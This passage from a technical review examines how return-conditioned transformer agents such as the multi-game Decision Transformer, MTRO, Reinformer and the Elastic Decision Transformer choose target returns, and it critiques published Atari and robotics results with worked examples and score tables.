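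The return-conditioned agent did better when trained on all the data than on the best episodes alone, and it also did better than behaviour cloning on the best episodes. This is good evidence for including weaker play in training and selecting high returns at test time. Lee and colleagues suggest that weaker players visit more varied situations and show the consequences of bad decisions. An agent trained only on the best games has few examples of how to recover from a poor position.

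The comparison provides weaker evidence about the best way to select high returns. Lee and colleagues used the same κ throughout, so a different κ or a well-chosen fixed target might have produced the same benefit from the full dataset.

### The untested choice of κ

Lee and colleagues used κ = 10 in every experiment and report no results for other values. They searched for good settings with the 40-million-parameter network and applied them to the larger one, and they chose the action cutoff that gave the highest scores. They do not explain how they chose κ. Chen and colleagues also used an exponent of 10 in their shortest-path example, but the two values are not equivalent because they multiply different quantities.

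In the four-return example, without a cutoff, changing κ has a large effect on the target:

| κ | Probability of requesting 100 | Average request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 18 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 28 |
| 10 | 30% | 57 |
| 20 | 98% | 99 |

When κ is 5, the software usually sets a common return as the target, but when κ is 20, it nearly always sets the rarest one. The agent's scores might change much less than the targets do. A researcher could check this by running the released network at several values of κ, without further training.

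Later work has reused parts of the method without filling this gap. *Elastic Decision Transformer* (2023), which trains an agent that varies how much of its history it uses, uses the same range from −20 to 100 and the same 85th-percentile sampling for 20 Atari games. This shows that the settings are usable in another system, but not that they are the best.

A single κ also has different effects in different games. It favours the highest return over the lowest by a factor of only 1.5 in a game with returns from 0 to 5, but by about 4,200 in a game with returns from 0 to 100. Tatematsu and Wachi point out that the shared rule may set target returns between 60 and 100 in games whose recordings contain no returns in that range, so they fit the preference to each game.

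## Fitting the preference for high returns to each game

Tatematsu and Wachi's Multi-Game Target Return Optimizer (MTRO) keeps the network that Lee and colleagues trained and changes only how the software draws the target return. It replaces the preference for high returns that all games shared with counts taken from each game's recordings. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the Asian Conference on Machine Learning in December 2025, with the same abstract as the preprint. The formulas and scores below come from the preprint.

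### One scale for 41 games

In a supplement to their paper, Lee, Nachum and colleagues plotted the clipped returns of the recorded episodes in each game. The highest axis label is 6 for Gravitar, 20 for Time Pilot, 30 for Battle Zone, 60 for Kangaroo, 800 for Krull and 1,500 for Atlantis. It is below 100 in 14 of the 41 training games and above 100 in 22.

The 14 low-return games are the ones that worry Tatematsu and Wachi. The network has often seen a return of 80 in other games, so it may give that return a little probability here too, which the tilt then magnifies. Take an invented game in which no recorded episode returned more than 20:

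| Return | Predicted probability | After the tilt (κ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 6% |
| 15 | 0.10 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.04 | 2% |
| 80 | 0.01 | 79% |

The software would request 80 on about four steps out of five, although no recording shows how to earn 80 in this game.

### Counting expert episodes

Instead of assuming that expertise grows exponentially with the return, Tatematsu and Wachi measure it. They take the recordings of one DQN agent and label the last 10% of its episodes in each game as expert, since the agent had by then practised the most. For each return R they calculate:

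expert share of R = expert episodes with return R / all episodes with return R

The software computes these shares once, before play, and multiplies the network's predictions by them. The next table shows this calculation for the invented game, with 100 recorded episodes and the same predictions as before.

| Return | All episodes | Expert episodes | Expert share | Chance of becoming the target |
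|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 30 | 2 | 0.07 | 21% |
| 15 | 16 | 5 | 0.31 | 40% |
| 20 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 39% |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | treated as 0 | 0 |

The return of 80 has disappeared, and the average target is about 16.

In Time Pilot, the measured shares rise roughly exponentially with the return but stop far below 100%. In Amidar, they are closer to a bell curve. The highest returns there came from late training less often than middling ones did, so MTRO favours middling returns.

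A share based on few episodes is unreliable. Suppose only one episode ended with a return of exactly 2, and it was a late episode that went badly. The expert share for 2 would then be 1, higher than the share for 20. Only a low predicted probability would keep the software from requesting a return of 2.

### Correcting the network's predictions

The second change deals with errors in the predictions themselves. Tatematsu and Wachi compared the network's predicted returns with the recorded ones and found large differences. In Breakout, for example, the network expected lower returns than the recordings contain. Their correction works as follows:

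1. For the first 20 steps, draw targets using the expert share and the unchanged predictions, and save the predictions.
2. Average the saved predictions and calculate their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the recorded returns. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical.
3. Set α = KL divergence + 1, and keep it for the rest of the episode.
4. On every later step, draw the target from this distribution:

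log P(R | expert) = log(expert share of R) + (1/α) × log(predicted probability of R) + (1 − 1/α) × log(recorded frequency of R) + constant

The predictions get full weight when the divergence is 0 and a quarter of the weight when it is 3. When the divergence is 1, α is 2, and the predictions and the recordings each get half the weight.

Suppose the network overestimates returns in the invented game and on average predicts the probabilities in the second column below. The divergence is 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.50) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.30) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.16) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.04), or about 1.

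| Return | Predicted | Recorded | Target, expert share only | Target, with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2% | 8% |
| 15 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 21% | 37% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 76% | 55% |

If the divergence were much larger, the predictions would have little effect on the target return. Multiplying the expert share by the recorded frequency would then give the distribution of returns in the expert episodes, which is 10 in 20% of cases, 15 in 50% and 20 in 30%. At that extreme, the software would request the returns the DQN agent scored late in its training, whatever is on the screen.

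The KL divergence in the formula is infinite if the network assigns any probability to a return that no recorded episode had, and this network assigns some to every return. The software must therefore smooth the counts or skip returns that have no episodes. Tatematsu and Wachi do not say which, and the choice could change α most in the low-return games.

A large divergence also doesn't necessarily mean that the network is wrong. The network learned from two DQN agents per game, while the counts come from one. Its predictions may also depend on the targets already in its input. During training, the return-to-go hardly changes from one step to the next, so after a target of 20 the network is likely to predict about 20 again. Part of the divergence could therefore come from the targets the software chose earlier.

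### The test on 39 games

Tatematsu and Wachi ran the released 200-million-parameter network, without further training, in the 39 games that have a published human score. They ran 50 episodes of each game with each method. One comparison method reduces the weight of the predictions to 1/α without adding anything to replace them.

The last column of the table is the IQM recalculated from the published average for each game, dropping nine games at each end.

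| Method | Published IQM | Games more than 10% better | Games more than 10% worse | IQM of the game averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tilt | 1.35 | – | – | 0.99 |
| Expert share only | 1.61 | 12 | 9 | 0.98 |
| Correction only | 1.37 | 8 | 12 | 0.77 |
| Expert share, weakened predictions | 1.59 | 12 | 7 | 0.93 |
| Full MTRO | 1.73 | 14 | 4 | 1.10 |

MTRO comes first on both measures, but its lead over the original tilt shrinks from 28% to 11%. On the recalculated figures, the expert share alone is no better than the tilt. Tatematsu and Wachi may have pooled all 1,950 episodes before dropping the extremes, which would give different numbers. Even so, their published baseline IQM of 1.35 is puzzling. It is higher than the 1.26 that Lee and colleagues reported, although Tatematsu and Wachi's run of the original method scored below Lee and colleagues' averages in 33 of the 39 games.

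The results vary widely between games. These are human-normalised scores, with the standard deviation over 50 episodes:

| Game | Original tilt | Expert share only | Correction only | Full MTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 8.49 ± 2.86 | 10.59 ± 3.36 | 8.39 ± 3.77 | 11.31 ± 2.76 |
| Atlantis | 3.94 ± 9.93 | 15.55 ± 19.08 | −0.27 ± 0.20 | 14.77 ± 19.66 |
| Krull | 1.02 ± 0.73 | 0.99 ± 0.93 | 6.38 ± 1.23 | 6.35 ± 1.30 |
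| Frostbite | 0.50 ± 0.20 | 0.11 ± 0.13 | 0.34 ± 0.20 | 0.19 ± 0.15 |

The expert share produces the gain in Atlantis, where an agent using the correction alone plays worse than random. In Krull, the whole gain comes from the correction. In Frostbite, the score falls by more than half, mostly because of the expert share.

With 50 episodes per game, the differences in all four games are too large to be due to chance, although the Atlantis average depends heavily on a few very long games. Most other games show no clear effect, as the gap between MTRO and the original tilt exceeds two standard errors in only ten games. Seven of these improved (Asterix, Atlantis, Battle Zone, Breakout, Hero, James Bond and Krull) and three got worse (Chopper Command, Frostbite and Seaquest). The count of 14 better and 4 worse includes some very small changes. In Zaxxon, for example, the score rose by more than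 a third, from 0.022 to 0.030, but both scores are close to random play.

### A weak baseline

Some of the gains may only make up for a poor run of the original method. The raw scores allow a comparison with the figures that Lee and colleagues published for a network of the same size:

| Game | Lee and colleagues, 2022 | Original tilt, rerun | Full MTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 291 | 246 | 327 |
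| Atlantis | 3,105,342 | 76,506 | 251,788 |
| Krull | 8,686 | 2,686 | 8,375 |
| Frostbite | 2,436 | 2,189 | 876 |
| Road Runner | 54,569 | 28,264 | 29,580 |
| Qbert | 13,734 | 6,065 | 6,257 |

In Krull, MTRO roughly restores the 2022 score. In Atlantis, it triples the rerun's score but still reaches less than a tenth of the 2022 score. The 2022 averages are higher than MTRO's in 27 of the 39 games.

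Tatematsu and Wachi do not explain why the rerun gave weaker results. Their algorithm lacks the percentile cutoffs that Lee and colleagues applied to returns and actions, and the game settings may also have differed. The comparison is still fair if every method ran under the same conditions, but it can't show that MTRO would improve on the tilt in the setup where the tilt worked best.

### Do reachable targets explain the gains?

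Tatematsu and Wachi attribute the improvement to feasible targets. If they are right, games whose returns never reach 100 should benefit most. Thirteen of these 14 low-return games were in the test. Seven scored higher with MTRO and six lower, and the median change was close to zero. Scores clearly rose in Battle Zone and James Bond and clearly fell in Chopper Command.

The three largest gains came in Atlantis, Krull and Breakout, and together they account for about 97% of the net rise in the plain average over all games. Recorded returns in these three games reach 100 or go far beyond it, so an unreachable target of 100 cannot explain the gains.

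In Crazy Climber, Enduro and Name This Game, all three methods that use the expert share have the same average score and standard deviation to two decimal places. That is very unlikely unless the methods requested the same returns at every step. They probably did so because recorded returns in these games run into the hundreds, which puts every expert episode in the top category, 100. All other returns then have an expert share of zero, leaving only one target to choose from.

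In such games, MTRO amounts to a fixed target of 100. In Atlantis, two of the three methods also have identical scores, so the target was probably 100 nearly all the time. The large gain would then come from asking for a high return more consistently, not from a more modest target. Recording the targets each method drew would show whether this is right.

### Whole-game counts late in a game

The expert shares and recorded frequencies describe the returns of whole episodes. This is appropriate at the first step, but the software keeps using the same counts later in the episode, when less return remains to be collected.

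Suppose experts broke between 30 and 50 bricks in every recorded episode of Breakout. The agent has broken 40 and is about to lose its last life. The network correctly assigns a probability of 0.999 to breaking 3 more bricks and 0.001 to breaking 30 more. Under the original tilt, the software requests 3 in 99% of cases. Under MTRO, a return of 3 has an expert share of zero, because no expert finished a whole game with 3 bricks, so the software requests 30 every time. The correction can't help, because it also uses whole-game frequencies, and a return whose probability is multiplied by zero is never requested.

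The target can never fall below the lowest return of any expert episode, however little of the game is left. In low-scoring games, this floor affects most of the episode. But in Atlantis, where a game can contain over a thousand scoring events, a target of 100 stays realistic until near the end.

It is less clear how much harm this does. In Freeway, the player earns a point for each crossing of a road, and recorded returns go up to about 30. If the late DQN games all finished near that figure, MTRO kept targeting about 30 even when there was time for only a few more crossings. Yet it averaged 29.90 points, compared to 29.86 with the original tilt. The problem may explain the fall in Frostbite, but so could an unrepresentative set of expert episodes.

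A developer could count steps instead of episodes. The expert share of 3 would then be the fraction of steps with 3 points still to come that belong to expert episodes, and small targets would be possible near the end of an episode. A more thorough solution is to forecast the remaining return from the play so far. The notification system in *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* does this by predicting quantiles of the return-to-go at each step, so its operators can request, for example, the 90th percentile.

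### Late training as a stand-in for expertise

Labelling the last 10% of episodes as expert assumes that the DQN agent kept improving, but it often didn't. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) describes sudden collapses in performance after a period of learning, such as a Breakout network that played poorly very late in its training. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that DQN's creators tested the agent every 4 million frames and reported the score of the best saved version, which may not be the last one. If an agent collapsed near the end, MTRO would treat its poor late games as expert play and aim for their returns.

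Lee and colleagues built their expert-only dataset from the 10% of episodes with the highest returns. This selection is safe from a late collapse, but it also includes lucky games by weak players. In MTRO, it would give every return above the 90th percentile an expert share of 1, so the method would no longer prefer higher returns above that threshold.

Tatematsu and Wachi acknowledge that the best way to identify expert data is open to discussion, and that some tasks may have no expert data. MTRO still labels a tenth of the episodes as expert. If the agent never improved at a game, its late episodes would look like all the others, and the expert share would be about 10% at every return. The preference for high returns would then vanish, and targets would be drawn from the ordinary predictions, which amounts to imitation. The original tilt would still favour higher returns.

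The method also requires the game to be identified in advance to look up the right counts, whereas Lee and colleagues' network works out the game from the screen. MTRO removes κ but introduces other settings: the 10% of episodes, the 20 steps and the formula for α. Tatematsu and Wachi report no results for alternatives to these settings. They also tested only one trained network, and another might not benefit in the same way.

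## Changing the target as points are collected

A target for a whole game goes out of date as soon as the agent scores, because the agent has already collected part of the return. The software can either subtract each reward from the target or discard the old target and estimate at every step how much the agent could still score. The multi-game agent uses the second method, drawing a new target at each step.

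### Subtracting each reward

The Decision Transformer subtracts each reward r from its current target R:

R_next = R − r

Subtracting each reward from the target gives the network a series of numbers like those it saw in training, because the labels in a recorded game follow the same rule. If the labels discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, the matching update is (R − r) / γ, where R is the current target and r is the reward just received.

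The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as closed-loop control, because the network receives the actual rewards and states at every step instead of planning the whole game in advance. But the target is adjusted only for points collected, so it can end up too high or too low. The table shows two moments in an invented game of 1,000 steps, with a starting target of 90.

| Step | Points so far | Remaining target | Further points in recordings from similar positions |
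|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 30 | 20 to 110 |
| 900 | 5 | 85 | 0 to 12 |

At step 200, the agent is far ahead of schedule, and its remaining target is 30 points. This good start weakens its later play, because a target of 30 leads it to favour the actions of players who earned only 30 more points in the remaining 800 steps, although some players earned 110.

At step 900, the remaining target is 85 points, far more than any recording gains from that step on. The target became unrealistic long before then, but it drops only when the agent scores.

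### Targets at or below zero

Suppose the agent that was ahead earns its other 30 points by step 400. The remaining target is then 0, with 600 steps to play. Training data normally includes steps labeled 0, after which the player earned no more points. In Breakout, these include the moments when the ball gets past the paddle on the last life. A network that follows a target of 0 would therefore imitate players who are about to lose.

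The next point lowers the target to −1. In a game where players never lose points, no training label is negative. Chen and colleagues describe a linear layer that converts the return into the network's internal numbers, so −1 probably has much the same effect as 0, but −500 is far from any label in training. In Pong, −5 is a normal label, meaning that the player was outscored by five points over the rest of the game.

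The remaining target can fall below zero even when the units are correct. *Elastic Decision Transformer* notes that this can happen in Atari because high scores often require long games. The damage depends on how closely the agent follows its target. Some agents hardly respond to it, as *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* found with a simulated running robot.

### Combining the best parts of several games

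Subtracting collected points from the target also limits the agent to a total that some single recorded game achieved. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, call this the consistency condition and illustrate its drawback with three recordings. The table uses their totals of 80, 81 and 75, but the individual rewards are invented. The return-to-go is in brackets.

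| Recording | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 40 (80) | 22 (40) | 18 (18) |
| Always action 2 | 46 (81) | 20 (35) | 15 (15) |
| Always action 3 | 5 (75) | 35 (70) | 35 (35) |

Each reward depends only on the step and the action, so an agent can switch between recordings. With a starting target of 81, the agent takes action 2 and earns 46, which lowers the target to 35. That target also matches action 2, which earns 20 and lowers the target to 15. The agent then earns the remaining 15, for a total of 81.

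If the software requests the highest recorded return-to-go at each step, the targets are 81, 70 and 35, the actions are 2, 3 and 3, and the total is 46 + 35 + 35 = 116. Researchers call this combination of partial successes "stitching". Subtraction can't produce it here, because subtracting the first reward of 46 from 81 gives a second target of 35 instead of the required 70.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with an ideal network, requesting the best recorded return from each state does at least as well as any target that obeys the consistency condition. An agent that follows the best recorded continuation earns at least what that recording earned, and it may reach a better continuation on the way. This reasoning requires a game without chance, because otherwise the best recorded return may have come from luck.

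The rule can still miss the best combination. If the recording that began with action 2 had totaled 60, the software would first request 80 and choose action 1. The agent would earn 40 + 35 + 35 = 110 instead of 116. Liu and colleagues show that an extended version that looks further ahead can find the best policy that the recordings support.

### Expectile regression

In a real game, the software can't look up the best return achievable from the current screen, so it needs a network to predict it. Ordinary regression isn't suitable because it predicts the average return rather than the best one.

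Expectile regression changes the penalty for errors. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) used it to estimate how good the best recorded actions are. For a recorded return g and a prediction ĝ, the loss is:

- m × (g − ĝ)² if the prediction is too low
- (1 − m) × (g − ĝ)² if the prediction is too high

The level m lies between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the loss penalizes predictions that are too high or too low equally, and the best prediction is the average. At 0.9, it penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount.

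In the six invented Breakout recordings from the introduction, three players broke 5 more bricks and three broke 40. The loss is smallest where the two weighted errors balance:

0.9 × (40 − ĝ) = 0.1 × (ĝ − 5)

The solution is ĝ = 36.5, compared with an average of 22.5. The next table adds a second case, in which only one player in 100 did well.

| Level m | Three games of 5, three of 40 | 99 games of 10, one of 50 |
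|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 10.4 |
| 0.9 | 36.5 | 13.3 |
| 0.99 | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| 0.999 | 40.0 | 46.4 |

The prediction can never exceed the best recorded return. If it did, every error would be on the high side, and lowering the prediction would reduce all of them. At the minimum, the following also holds:

total shortfall = ((1 − m) / m) × total excess

The shortfall is the sum of the gaps between the prediction and all returns above it, and the excess is the same sum for returns below it. As m approaches 1, the factor (1 − m) / m approaches zero. The excess is bounded, so the shortfall must also approach zero, which happens only when the prediction approaches the best return.

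*QHyer* (2026) tested this in a grid world small enough to calculate the true maximum. At a level of 0.99, the predictions explained 99.5% of the variation in the true values. This result may not carry over to games where good play is rare. In the table, with one good game in 100, the same level gives a target of 30, which no recorded player earned.

Liu and colleagues make this objection to expectiles and propose quantile regression instead, which penalises the absolute error rather than the squared error. With enough data and no randomness, it recovers the best return exactly if the quantile level is above 1 − c/2, where c is the share of recordings that achieve that return. If one recording in 100 achieves it, the level must be above 0.995. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* also uses quantiles.

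Neither method removes the need to choose a number. In a simulated maze, Liu and colleagues varied the share of recordings that reached the goal. When 10% did, a level of 0.95 let the agent combine recordings successfully, while 0.85 did not. When only 1% did, the agent needed 0.99. The right level depends on how rare good play is, which a developer may not know.

### Reinformer

Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinformer*, built an agent around this estimate. As in the multi-game agent, each step's tokens come in the order state, return, action. In training, the network learns to predict the recorded action and the expectile of the return, with equal weight on the two losses. During play, the software repeats four steps:

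1. Give the network the current state and recent history.
2. Predict the highest return still available.
3. Insert that prediction as the target, and choose an action.
4. Carry out the action and observe the next state.

The software never uses the rewards that arrive during play, so there is nothing to subtract and no mismatch of units.

Zhuang and colleagues use a small maze to argue against very large hand-set targets. Reaching the goal is worth 1 and hitting a bomb is worth −1. One recording begins at the start but misses the goal. Another begins elsewhere, crosses the first recording's path, and reaches the goal. With a target of 0, the agent reaches the crossing and then follows the first recording away from the goal. With a target of 1, the agent might walk into the bomb, because no recording from the start earned 1 and the agent is therefore outside its data from the first step. If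 the target were re-estimated along the way, it would be 0 at the start and 1 at the crossing.

Besides the bomb thought experiment, they ran a direct comparison on mazes with a simulated four-legged robot. They trained a network with the return loss and ran it both with predicted targets and with the highest return in the dataset as the starting target. Predicted targets improved scores by 19% in two small mazes, where some recordings cover the whole route, and by 70% in two medium mazes, where the agent has to combine recordings.

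That 70% gain is relative to a low starting score. The next table compares the average scores of Reinformer and other methods, on a scale where 100 is expert play. Implicit Q-learning is a standard method that learns the value of actions and needs no target return.

| Simulated task | Datasets | Behaviour cloning | Decision Transformer | Implicit Q-learning | Reinformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
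| Walking and running | 9 | 51.9 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| Ball in a maze | 3 | 1.2 | 28.5 | 46.2 | 63.4 |
| Kitchen robot | 3 | 51.5 | – | 53.3 | 66.2 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 4 | 35.7 | 31.6 | 81.4 | 43.5 |

Reinformer's advantage over the Decision Transformer is small in the walking and running tasks and larger in the mazes, as expected from the stitching argument. But choosing a better target closes only part of the gap to methods that learn action values. In the medium mazes with the four-legged robot, Reinformer scored 13.2 and 10.6, against about 80 for implicit Q-learning.

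Some of the advantage may also come from tuning. Zhuang and colleagues adjusted the level m, the history length and the training time for each dataset, and took many of the competing methods' scores from earlier papers. For the four-legged robot, they report the best score during training instead of the final one.

In HalfCheetah, the running robot, the predicted returns fell towards zero as the episode went on and matched what the robot then earned. At m = 0.999 the predictions were too high, and on some tasks this setting made play worse. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the network was fitting a few extreme returns. In one kitchen episode, the target stayed high until the end, though the robot completed only half of its tasks. An agent that is still trying can therefore have a high target late in an episode even when it is unlikely to succeed.

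### How much a fresh estimate is worth

Liu and colleagues tested the same idea on the nine walking and running datasets with a simpler network. They compared it with starting targets set at 70%, 90% and 110% of the way from a random agent's return to an expert's.

| Way of setting the target | Average score |
|---|---|
| 70% | 54.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 |
| 110% | 55.9 |
| Best of the three for each dataset | 65.2 |
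| Expectile estimate, level 0.99 | 65.3 |
| Quantile estimate, level 0.99 | 66.9 |

The fourth row takes the highest of the three published scores for each dataset. It almost equals the expectile result, so on average the estimate did about as well as trying three targets in the real environment and keeping the best. That is useful when such trials are difficult or impossible, but it doesn't show that the estimate beats a well-chosen fixed target.

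With a Decision Transformer as the network, the gain was smaller, from 74.7 to about 76.5. More than half of it came from one dataset for Walker, the two-legged robot. A network that takes a long history as input may already infer much of what the estimate provides.

All of this evidence comes from simulated robots and mazes. Neither Zhuang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested their methods on Atari.

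### The Elastic Decision Transformer

The Elastic Decision Transformer (2023) also predicts a high expectile of the return, but uses it for a different purpose. Clumsy play in the history can lead to more of it, but a network that sees only the current screen can continue like a skilled player who reached the same screen. The software therefore chooses how much history to show the network:

1. Predict the 0.99 expectile of the return for histories of 1, 3, 5 and more steps, up to a maximum of 30 in Atari.
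2. Keep the history with the highest prediction.
3. With that history, predict the probability of every return and draw a target using the high-return tilt, with κ = 10.
4. Choose an action for that target.

The expectile is used to select the history, and Lee and colleagues' method is used to set the target. *Elastic Decision Transformer* explains that using the expectile directly as the target would be too conservative and the tilt led to better actions in practice.

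A full calculation of the expectile at test time would need a return drawn for every step of every candidate history. As a shortcut, the software hides all the returns in the input except the first, so the estimate depends on the screens, the actions and that initial return. Zhuang and colleagues reran the method on other tasks and found it highly sensitive to the initial return, possibly because that value stays in the input. The method may therefore rely on hand-set targets more than it appears to.

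The Atari test used 20 games, chosen at random from the 41, with one network for all of them. The table shows some of the scores, averaged over three trials.

| Game | Elastic Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 220 | 181 | 2 |
| Qbert | 11,740 | 7,978 | 164 |
| Seaquest | 4,411 | 2,628 | 68 |
| Freeway | 26.0 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Time Pilot | 2,738 | 3,037 | 3,568 |
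| Wizard of Wor | 222 | 385 | 564 |

The elastic version scored higher in 15 of the 20 games. The interquartile mean of the game averages, calculated from the published scores, is 46% of the human reference for the elastic version and 31% for the other. In four games, including the last two in the table, the elastic version did worse than random play.

This is the best game evidence among these methods, but it is weak evidence about the target itself. The elastic agent varies the length of its history as well as drawing its target from predictions, and either could explain the gain. An experiment on simulated robots kept the return prediction but fixed the history at 5 or 20 steps. The average score over eight datasets was 60.5 with 5 steps, 63.5 with 20 and 71.3 with the variable history, so choosing the history mattered a great deal, at least on those tasks.

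### Whether the network needs earlier targets

A target that is re-estimated at each step can jump between steps, and the input then contains a series of targets that no recorded game would produce. This matters only if the network uses the earlier targets.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that only the latest target return should matter. Suppose the last four targets were 90, 89, 89 and 88. The differences are the rewards 1, 0 and 1, so the series contains only the current target of 88 and three past rewards. In the standard mathematical model of a partly visible environment, past observations and actions are enough to work out everything relevant about the current situation, so past rewards add no information.

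The argument also applies to fresh estimates calculated from the same history that the network sees, but not to targets that depend on outside information, such as a person's changing instructions.

The network processes only observations and actions, so each step needs two tokens instead of three. The current target then rescales and shifts the network's internal values just before the network chooses an action, a technique called adaptive layer normalisation. The computation needed to compare tokens grows with the square of their number, so it falls to about (2/3)² = 4/9 of the amount needed with three tokens per step.

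Wang and colleagues also tested an otherwise ordinary Decision Transformer that hides the old targets. The table gives average scores over nine walking and running datasets.

| Network | Average score |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 75.0 |
| Same network, old targets hidden | 75.3 |
| Current target applied after the transformer | 82.6 |

Hiding the old targets changed almost nothing, which supports the claim that they are unnecessary but also suggests that they did little harm. Most of the gain must come from the new way of applying the current target, and almost half of it came from one dataset for the one-legged robot Hopper.

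The only game in the January paper is 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The agent receives a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile and nothing otherwise. All three networks averaged 0.93. This shows that the simpler design works in a game with discrete moves, but it is a weak test of whether earlier targets help. The agent collects no rewards before the goal, so there is nothing to subtract from the target. It stays at 1, and the earlier targets only repeat the current one.

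The same group qualified its claim in May 2026 in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*. Wang and colleagues again remove the return from the token sequence, but combine it with the state representation, either before or after the transformer. For walking and running, they report the same nine scores as in January, so these don't provide independent confirmation.

The new evidence comes from tasks in which a simulated hand handles a pen, a hammer or a door, and a tiny change in position can cause a large jump in reward. Adaptive layer normalisation had worked well for walking and running but failed on these tasks. A version that compares the states with all the returns in the window did much better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the series of returns can reveal important events that the states don't show clearly.

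The Decision Transformer averaged 32.2 over six datasets. Taking the best of several designs for each dataset raised the average to 53.1, while the best single design averaged 48.3. The May paper contains no game results. Atari could resemble either group of tasks, since a small change on the screen sometimes determines whether the agent scores. A developer who changes the target during play should therefore test the agent once with the old targets visible and once with them hidden.

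### When to subtract and when to re-estimate

Subtracting the points collected so far from the target suits an agent that should finish with a set total. If an opponent should score 90 and already has 60, the target should be 30, even if the opponent could earn more. When it reaches 90, the target should be zero, because the opponent should stop scoring. If it overshoots in a game without negative rewards, the software should keep the target at zero.

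The target can still be impossible to reach late in a game. One solution combines the two schemes by setting the target to the lower of the remaining total and the estimated best return. In the earlier example, the target at step 900 would be about 12 instead of 85.

Re-estimation suits an agent that should play as well as it can, because the target doesn't drop too low after a good start or stay impossibly high after a bad one. Support for this is strongest in simulated mazes, where the agent has to combine recordings. For Atari, the support comes mainly from the reasoning above and from agents that also differ in other ways. A developer who already has a good fixed target for a game should test re-estimation against it before switching.

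## Measuring how much play changes with the target

A target sweep runs one trained agent at several target returns and records the score at each. Nothing else changes between runs, so any difference in play comes from the target or from chance. Many of the comparisons described so far also changed the network, the data or the length of the history.

### Running a sweep and reading the curve

1. Choose targets that run from the lowest recorded returns to somewhat above the highest, in the same units as the training labels.
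2. Keep everything else fixed, including the trained network, the length of its history and the way the software picks actions.
3. Play the same number of episodes at each target.
4. Record the return of every episode in the target's units, and the raw score too if it differs.
5. Repeat the sweep with networks from separate training runs.
6. Plot the average return against the target, and add a diagonal line where the two are equal.

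If an agent draws its own targets, a developer can sweep the strength of the tilt, κ, instead.

The table shows four invented Breakout agents. The best game in their training data broke 60 bricks.

| Target | Follows the request | Stays flat | Levels off | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 41 | 11 | 12 |
| 20 | 19 | 40 | 22 | 21 |
| 40 | 41 | 42 | 39 | 38 |
| 60 | 58 | 39 | 55 | 57 |
| 80 | 77 | 41 | 57 | 35 |
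| 100 | 96 | 40 | 56 | 14 |
| Average error | 2.2 | 28.8 | 12.7 | 23.2 |

An agent plays best at the target where its curve is highest. For the agent whose curve levels off, any target of 60 or more works, but the agent whose curve falls needs a target close to 60. For play at a set level, the relevant measure is the curve's distance from the diagonal.

The average error alone can be misleading. The flat and falling agents have similar average errors, but only the falling agent follows the target return, which it does for every target up to 60.

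### Atari results

In a paper published in 2021, Chen and colleagues gave the original Decision Transformer a range of target returns and measured the returns it achieved. They report that the two were highly correlated in every task and matched almost perfectly in Pong. In Seaquest, some targets above the highest recorded return also worked, which they take as a sign that the network can sometimes extrapolate.

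An agent's returns can correlate highly with the target without being close to it. If an agent earned 30 plus a tenth of the target, the correlation would be perfect, but a target of 100 would produce a return of only 40.

Tanaka and colleagues measured the error directly. They spaced seven targets evenly across the range of recorded returns, from the bottom 5% to the top 5%. They trained three networks per game and played ten episodes with each network at each target. They scaled returns so that the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. The table gives the average absolute error for the Decision Transformer and for their own design, the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer. The ± figures are standard errors over the three networks.

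| Game | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 21.8 ± 5.2 | 11.9 ± 3.3 |
| Pong | 20.4 ± 0.4 | 10.4 ± 2.1 |
| Qbert | 184.1 ± 137.0 | 40.7 ± 6.3 |
| Seaquest | 42.5 ± 18.6 | 21.0 ± 4.6 |

These per-game errors are a safer guide than the paper's overall percentages, which differ between its introduction and its results.

An agent that ignored the target and always scored 50 would have an average error of 28.6 on this scale. The Decision Transformer did only slightly better in Breakout and Pong, and did worse in Seaquest. Its error in Qbert was so large that many games must have scored far above the highest target, since a score can't fall much below zero. Two other transformer designs had Qbert errors above 175, so the problem isn't limited to one network.

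Tanaka and colleagues ran the Decision Transformer's released code and don't say whether they corrected its apparent mismatch of units. The mismatch may cause part of the error, but it can't explain the error in Pong.

The Pong figure also seems to contradict the close match that Chen and colleagues found. This may be because Chen and colleagues plotted average returns, while Tanaka and colleagues define the error for individual episodes. Suppose the target is a draw, and the agent wins half its games by 8 points and loses the other half by 8. The average matches the target exactly, but every game misses it by 8 points, which is 20% of a 40-point range.

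### The range of targets affects the result

For HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, the published sweeps appear to disagree even more. Chen and colleagues found that the achieved return matched the target nearly perfectly, while *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* reports that the robot hardly responded to the target.

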